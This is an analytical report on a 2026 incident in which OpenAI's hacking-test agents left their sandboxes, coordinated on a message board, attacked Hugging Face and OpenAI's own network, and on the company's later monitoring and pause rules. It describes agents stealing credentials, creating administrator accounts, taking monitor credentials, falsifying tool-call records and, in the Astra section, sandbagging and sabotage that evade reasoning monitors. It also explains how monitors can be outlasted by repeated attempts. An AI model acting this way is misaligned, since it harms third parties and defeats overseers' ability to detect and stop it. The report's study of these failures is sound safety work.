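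The refusals had a purpose, because a filter that let through anyone claiming to investigate an attack would be easy to bypass. In this case, however, the refusals hindered the victim, while the attacking agents ran without OpenAI's usual filters. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The switch also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it, and says that its experience is not an argument against filters on hosted models.

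The logs also omitted the agents' reasoning. From the commands they did record, Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning at OpenAI, concluded that most of the effort went into learning how the test's scoring program worked. The difference didn't affect which credentials Hugging Face had to replace, but it matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

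### From an alert to a stop on 19 July

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

OpenAI's next alert concerned its own network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI gives these times:

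| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gained full control of a server that ran the package store |
| 16:48 | An agent created an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders began stopping the test runs |
| 00:55 on 20 July | Responders deleted the administrator account |

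The alert came early enough that OpenAI could have prevented all of the agents' actions in the table by halting the runs within an hour and then investigating, but it took too long to decide and then to stop them. 12:03 UTC was shortly after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The company doesn't say whether the timing contributed to the delay.

The theft of the monitoring tool's credentials shows another risk of stopping agents slowly. Agents with enough access could interfere with the system meant to detect them. A monitor's credentials should be as inaccessible to agents as the monitor's logs.

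Stopping the tests didn't remove what the agents had left behind, so in the first hours of 20 July responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the package store that they had used for messages. Some of the damage on 19 July had come from an earlier, incomplete clean-up that left old key material in the store. Agents running on a different internal model had found it and used it to regain administrator access.

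Finding every copy of the research model took longer still. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version in use and shut that down too. An order to halt an agent works only if the company knows everywhere the agent is running. OpenAI had no single control that could find and halt every run of a particular test or model, and it began building one after the incident.

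OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face attack almost by accident. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that the credentials could be cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the same sequence from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its investigation. Neither company had worked out the connection separately, but they established it within a day by combining their records.

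### Was the attack too fast for people?

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's summary, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes. That period is four days, 11 hours and 46 minutes, or 387,960 seconds, so the average interval was

387,960 ÷ 17,600 ≈ 22 seconds per action.

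One action every 22 seconds is very slow compared with automated trading. Knight's faulty router averaged more than 32,000 trades in the same time. A security expert might manage to glance at one action every 22 seconds, but not to investigate it before the next arrived.

The true rate was higher, because these are only the actions that Hugging Face could recover from logs on an outside server, and the agents also worked elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack, so the recovered actions would average only 25 per agent over four and a half days. From late on 8 July to the end of 13 July, agents also posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their board, or about one every six seconds. The rate of messages peaked on 11 July.

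An average also doesn't show how quickly the attack grew. When agents first obtained data from Hugging Face on the morning of 11 July, about 20% of those on the message board were taking part. Participation soon rose above 90%, much as the rate at Knight rose while the fault continued.

Hugging Face had good reason to treat the number of actions as a problem in itself. Most of the actions failed, but each failure added a weak signal to the records, and the few successes were hidden among them. SANS notes that the early probes individually fell below staff's threshold for escalation. Lowering that threshold for every alert would have produced more false alarms, so connecting the weak signals automatically was the better remedy.

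Still, there was a lot of time between the main events:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's 27 June alert to the first data leak at Hugging Face | About two weeks |
| First data leak to the first command that agents ran on Hugging Face's production servers | 11 and a half hours |
| First such command to administrator access in several groups of servers | Under 13 hours |
| First data leak to the last recovered action | Almost 58 hours |
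| OpenAI's 19 July alert to the first stops | Five hours and 34 minutes |

Slow escalation was therefore the main failure, especially at OpenAI. Its responders had traced the agents' activity to the right test on 27 June. They could have decided in a few minutes, without judging thousands of actions, whether to pause that experiment until someone understood why supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages.

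The case against Hugging Face is weaker, because OpenAI had not warned it and it had to pick out the attack from normal traffic. It could still have limited the damage at human speed. If it had closed the flaw and replaced the exposed credentials within six hours of the first leak, the agents would probably not have run their first command on its servers that afternoon. But it would first have had to recognise the leak, and the agents' many failed attempts made that harder.

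Speed mattered more after the agents had gained access. They went from one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, so if an alert went unread overnight, the response could come too late. But a team that responded within an hour could have prevented most of the spread. OpenAI has since set time limits for deciding whether to pause suspicious activity, and it claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

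### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They examined the activity of about 1,200 agents that had used the message board. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from the board. Many entries were fragments of files, and the full set made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

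No person could have read all the transcripts, many of which were several million tokens long. A transcript of one million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts and summarise what they found, often with one agent directing many others. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, analysing one such transcript from each agent in a fleet of 30,000 would cost about $9 million, which a company could afford after a serious incident but probably not every week.

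Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had to trust the analysis agents, which made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time and probably others that they never found. The agents also wrote more than a thousand pages of reports, which were hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked samples by hand, but a short extract from a transcript could be hard to interpret without reading much of what came before it.

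GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they described, so they may have made the attackers' reasoning look too innocent or their teamwork too impressive. More seriously, the same model had taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it, and the rest ran on the internal research model. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer could also have made errors, but it would have had no part in the attack.

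The investigators believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without the model.

They checked whether their data was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This test doesn't rely on a model's overall summary, and a company could use it to check its own records.

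The investigators had first received only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These left out most of the agents that had used the board. When the investigators received the fuller set for their third visit, they revised their conclusions substantially. For instance, they had thought that the word "PHASEONE" in many messages meant a stage of a project, but it was part of the name of an agent that was directing many of the others.

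The records also had flaws. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of at least one tool call. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless those logs are separate from the transcripts. If they are, future investigators should receive both to compare.

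OpenAI paid no fee for the investigation, but it could remove confidential information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour up to 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, and the later compromise of OpenAI's network. The investigators therefore did not examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June or why the first stops on 19 July took more than five hours. The only public account of either comes from OpenAI.

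## OpenAI's monitoring and escalation rules after the attack

In August 2026 OpenAI published new rules for how its staff must respond when a monitor raises an alert about an AI agent. Staff have a deadline for deciding whether to pause the agent's work, and they should pause it if they still can't rule out a problem by then. On 27 June, by contrast, OpenAI's responders had let the hacking test continue without having to show that it was safe.

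### What OpenAI already monitored

By March 2026, OpenAI had a monitor that checked, after the fact, the coding agents its own staff use. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI researcher on the forum LessWrong, describes it. A language model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent saw and did in a session, including its written reasoning. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups.

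In five months the system examined tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as scheming, in which an agent steadily pursues a hidden goal. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate alerts, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read carefully. Many of these alerts came from staff testing the system.

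A low count is good news only if the monitor detects most of what goes wrong. As evidence that it does, OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, as well as others. A reader on LessWrong objected that this was a weak test, because employees report only what they notice, and asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against agents that try to evade it. The researcher replied that an agent would first have to think of a way to evade the monitor, and that the monitor should detect this because OpenAI's models seemed unable to control what they wrote in their reasoning.

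Another reader worried that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor itself, since a scheming model might not report its own copies. The researcher agreed that this was a concern and said several monitors, including older models, check each session.

The 99.9% figure described only coding work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company also monitored many of its main training runs, but that none of these monitors ran on the security tests behind the July attack. OpenAI therefore had no monitoring on agents it had told to find and use security flaws.

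### A monitor for long sessions

OpenAI had also begun to monitor whole sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) appeared on 20 July, the day the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It concerns a different model, which OpenAI built to work on a problem for very long periods. When staff tried this model, it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted, and OpenAI withdrew it until new safeguards were ready.

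One of these safeguards is a monitor that assesses where a series of steps is leading. For example, an agent might copy a password from a settings file into a report and then upload the report. A check that examines only the upload may not recognise the password.

The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The pause stops the agent before a person has to understand the problem. But the user wants the task finished and may not know much about security.

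OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no numbers. One missed action was a command to end every program the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran. Rating it low severity seems generous, unless nothing important was running there. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay, so chance may explain part of the improvement.

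### The August plan, step by step

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would expand its monitoring of reasoning, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its technical report on the incident, published eight days later, gives more detail. An alert should now lead to a stop as follows:

1. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and looks for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get past security. OpenAI requires this for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in the class of its successor, GPT-6 Astra, it requires the same whenever they use tools.
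2. If the monitor finds something worrying, the system notifies security and research staff. The goal is to do this within 30 minutes.
3. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment.
4. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
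5. If nobody answers the page within a short time, software will end the test. OpenAI was still building this step in August, and its eventual aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same two 30-minute periods. The period for notifying staff is no shorter than it was for coding agents in March. The improvements are in coverage, the round-the-clock pager and the duty to pause.

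That duty depends on what counts as a false positive, which is hard to decide in a hacking test. The alert of 27 June was correct, but a responder could still have dismissed the scanning as normal for such a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

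When OpenAI published its plan, it was still developing a list of triggers that require escalation, with a set response for each level of severity. It named three kinds of behaviour for the list: attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or separate runs, and getting past another company's security controls. Under this list, the message board alone would have been a reason to escalate in June, no matter how normal the hacking looked.

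OpenAI also intends to decide who may pause work, isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart. Authority over restarts matters as much as authority over pauses because OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, before the leaders of its response understood that agents had been working together. The published plan lists these decisions but doesn't name the people or teams who will make them.

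An order to pause also has to reach every agent involved. After the attack, OpenAI began building a tool to find and halt tests by type of work, type of agent or task. Even with such a tool, stopping the agents would add time to the two half-hours. The plan also doesn't define the "relevant activity" that staff must pause. If agents from many runs are cooperating, pausing only the run that raised the alert leaves the others working.

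Other alarms in the plan don't depend on monitoring an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are traps that no legitimate task should touch. A typical example is a false password, since any attempt to use it is suspicious. OpenAI is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work. With a probe like this, Citigroup could have discovered that a software bug had disabled one of its alerts.

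### How much can happen in an hour

If OpenAI's staff use both half-hours in full, 3,600 seconds pass between the monitor's finding and the order to pause. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, with one recovered action every 22 seconds, the exposure is

3,600 ÷ 22 ≈ 160 actions.

For the example fleet it is

3,000 × 3,600 = 10.8 million actions.

The true exposure would be higher, because the first half-hour starts only when the monitor has found something. Reading a long session and shutting down the agents also take time. But staff could decide in five minutes if the alert is clear.

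Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how the harm develops. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report and the earlier cases give these intervals:

| From | To | Time | Would a stop after one hour have come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent prepares the file used in the first data leak | First data leak at Hugging Face | 86 minutes | Yes |
| First data leak | Agents share the stolen credentials on their message board | 26 minutes | No |
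| First data leak | First command on Hugging Face's production servers | 11 and a half hours | Yes |
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July | Agents read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes | Yes |
| Knight's router starts faulty trading | Staff stop it | 45 minutes | No |
| An agent sends a command to delete a database | The database is gone | Usually seconds | No |

The rule therefore suits threats that build up over hours or days, in which agents explore, fail many times and gradually gain access. It works best if the monitor detects the preparation. An alert at 03:12 UTC on 11 July, when the agent had its file ready, would have led to a pause by 04:12, 26 minutes before the first leak. An alert at the moment of the leak would have come too late to stop the credentials from spreading, but a pause would still have prevented most of what followed.

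An hour is far too long for a single irreversible action such as a payment, a deletion or the publication of a secret. Such actions need fixed limits and checks that can block them in advance. EU trading firms must raise an alert within five seconds, compared with OpenAI's goal of 30 minutes, but they have no deadline for deciding what to do about it. OpenAI's plan has such a deadline, which could have shortened the delay of more than five hours between the alert and the first stops on 19 July. It would not have sped up detection, which took even longer. The alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

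OpenAI also needs enough people to apply the rule. If each of the seven moderate alerts a day from coding agents took a team the full 30 minutes, they would take three and a half hours in total. If monitoring all training runs and tests raised the number tenfold, the alerts would take 35 hours a day, too much for one team even if it worked around the clock. OpenAI limits the load by paging staff only for the most severe alerts. But an alert that the system rates too low may then wait until someone is at work, as happened at Hugging Face in July.

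On 31 August, Anthropic described its response after several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A classifier now runs during its internal security tests and looks for agents that aggressively probe or try to leave the test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person. If it recognises the first wrong action, no harmful activity gets through, whereas OpenAI's rule allows up to an hour of activity. A false alarm ends one test run, which someone can repeat. This works because the classifier looks for a few kinds of behaviour that a test should never need. OpenAI's monitors look for a much wider range, including deception, where a person's judgement is more useful. For most other internal use of its strongest agents, Anthropic relies on monitors that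 read the records afterwards. Before the incidents, it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It has published no error rates for the new classifier.

### Testing the new monitors on the old attack

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have noticed the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because agents reached the internet on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first data leak, and rebuilt their message board the same day. Many of them also described in their reasoning what they were doing. If staff had then followed the new rule, they would have paused the tests with more than two days to spare.

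Still, OpenAI ran this test itself, after the attack. While reviewing old records, it improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the attack. It doesn't say whether the system it tested includes those improvements. If it does, the result shows that the monitor can recognise an attack OpenAI had already studied, but is weak evidence that it would recognise a new one.

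The claim also leaves out false alarms. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in this test, all told to hack something. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless agents, the real alert would have arrived among 200 false ones. A better test would lock the monitor's settings beforehand, mix records of several kinds of attack with ordinary ones, and have outsiders count the attacks caught and the false alarms.

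Paging staff would not, by itself, have stopped the agents. OpenAI's staff had not stopped them after the warnings in May and June, so the better monitor is of little use without the duty to pause the agents.

OpenAI's second retrospective test used Auto-review, the automated reviewer in its coding agent. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many records it tested, who decided which actions were dangerous, or how many harmless actions Auto-review flagged.

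Catching most dangerous actions may not be enough against agents that keep trying. Suppose the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each dangerous action. An agent that makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the software stops the agent after three denials in a row, as Codex does, and the agent makes only dangerous attempts, that chance falls to 27% (1 − 0.9³). Among 700 agents, about 190 would still succeed at least once. Stopping agents this way works much better when an alert about one agent also leads someone to check the rest.

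OpenAI reports the largest effect from a simpler measure, which was running agents with the standard instructions and surrounding software of its products. Agents in the test were then over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. OpenAI had left these instructions and software out of the July tests. Safeguards that block a model would distort a test of its full ability, but OpenAI could still have used a monitor that only observes, since that doesn't affect the score until somebody pauses the run.

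### When the reasoning gives less away

Most of the plan depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts. Fortune notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that this text does not always describe a model's motives accurately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

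Such precautions can fail by accident. Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this, because a model could learn to write acceptable reasoning and leave out the rest. It traced the problem to several incorrect settings.

In September OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides secret messages in ordinary text. The model's official documentation calls the change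 a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning, as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports. In March, the OpenAI researcher on LessWrong had defended the coding monitor by pointing out that models couldn't control their reasoning, a defence that Astra's greater control made much weaker.

These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and a model that can hide its plans may not be planning any misbehaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But a monitor flags only the misbehaviour it detects. If two models each misbehave in 100 sessions, and the monitor catches 80 of one model's and 40 of the other's, the second model gets half as many flags despite misbehaving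 just as often. OpenAI also reports that Astra was better at staying within its authorised limits in other tests, so better behaviour probably explains at least part of the drop.

A monitor can still read Astra's tool calls, whatever Astra writes in its reasoning. An agent that deliberately does poor work is harder to catch, because no single action in the trace is harmful. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check a model's behaviour beyond reading its reasoning. Meanwhile, it has extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

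### The September incident and an 11-day pause

In September, soon after OpenAI introduced its new rules, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said that it had contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It ended on 1 October, so it began on 20 September.

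Neither news report gives the time of the first alert or of the stop, so it is unclear whether OpenAI kept to its 30-minute limits in the September incident. OpenAI did handle restarting differently than in July, when it resumed its security tests a day after rebuilding the package store. In September it stopped work on a whole class of models over one model's limited access, and searched for other weaknesses before it started again.

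For this search, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and wrong settings in OpenAI's services. They used these to leave their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they should have had no contact with. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, also describes new offline environments for training and testing. The number of flaws is a reason to doubt that the August measures alone would have been enough, but it also shows that the pause was useful.

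According to The Tribune, OpenAI said the search had found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it. The word "trivially" doesn't rule out a more difficult route. Since July the company has also been reviewing its models' activity more broadly, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. The total doesn't indicate how serious the cases were, but if many were found only in a later review, OpenAI's monitors or staff missed them when they happened.

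On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, whose staff had investigated the July attack, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems conducted earlier in 2026. According to The Straits Times, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. Unmonitored actions would not start either of the 30-minute periods. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but they had not verified the fixes.
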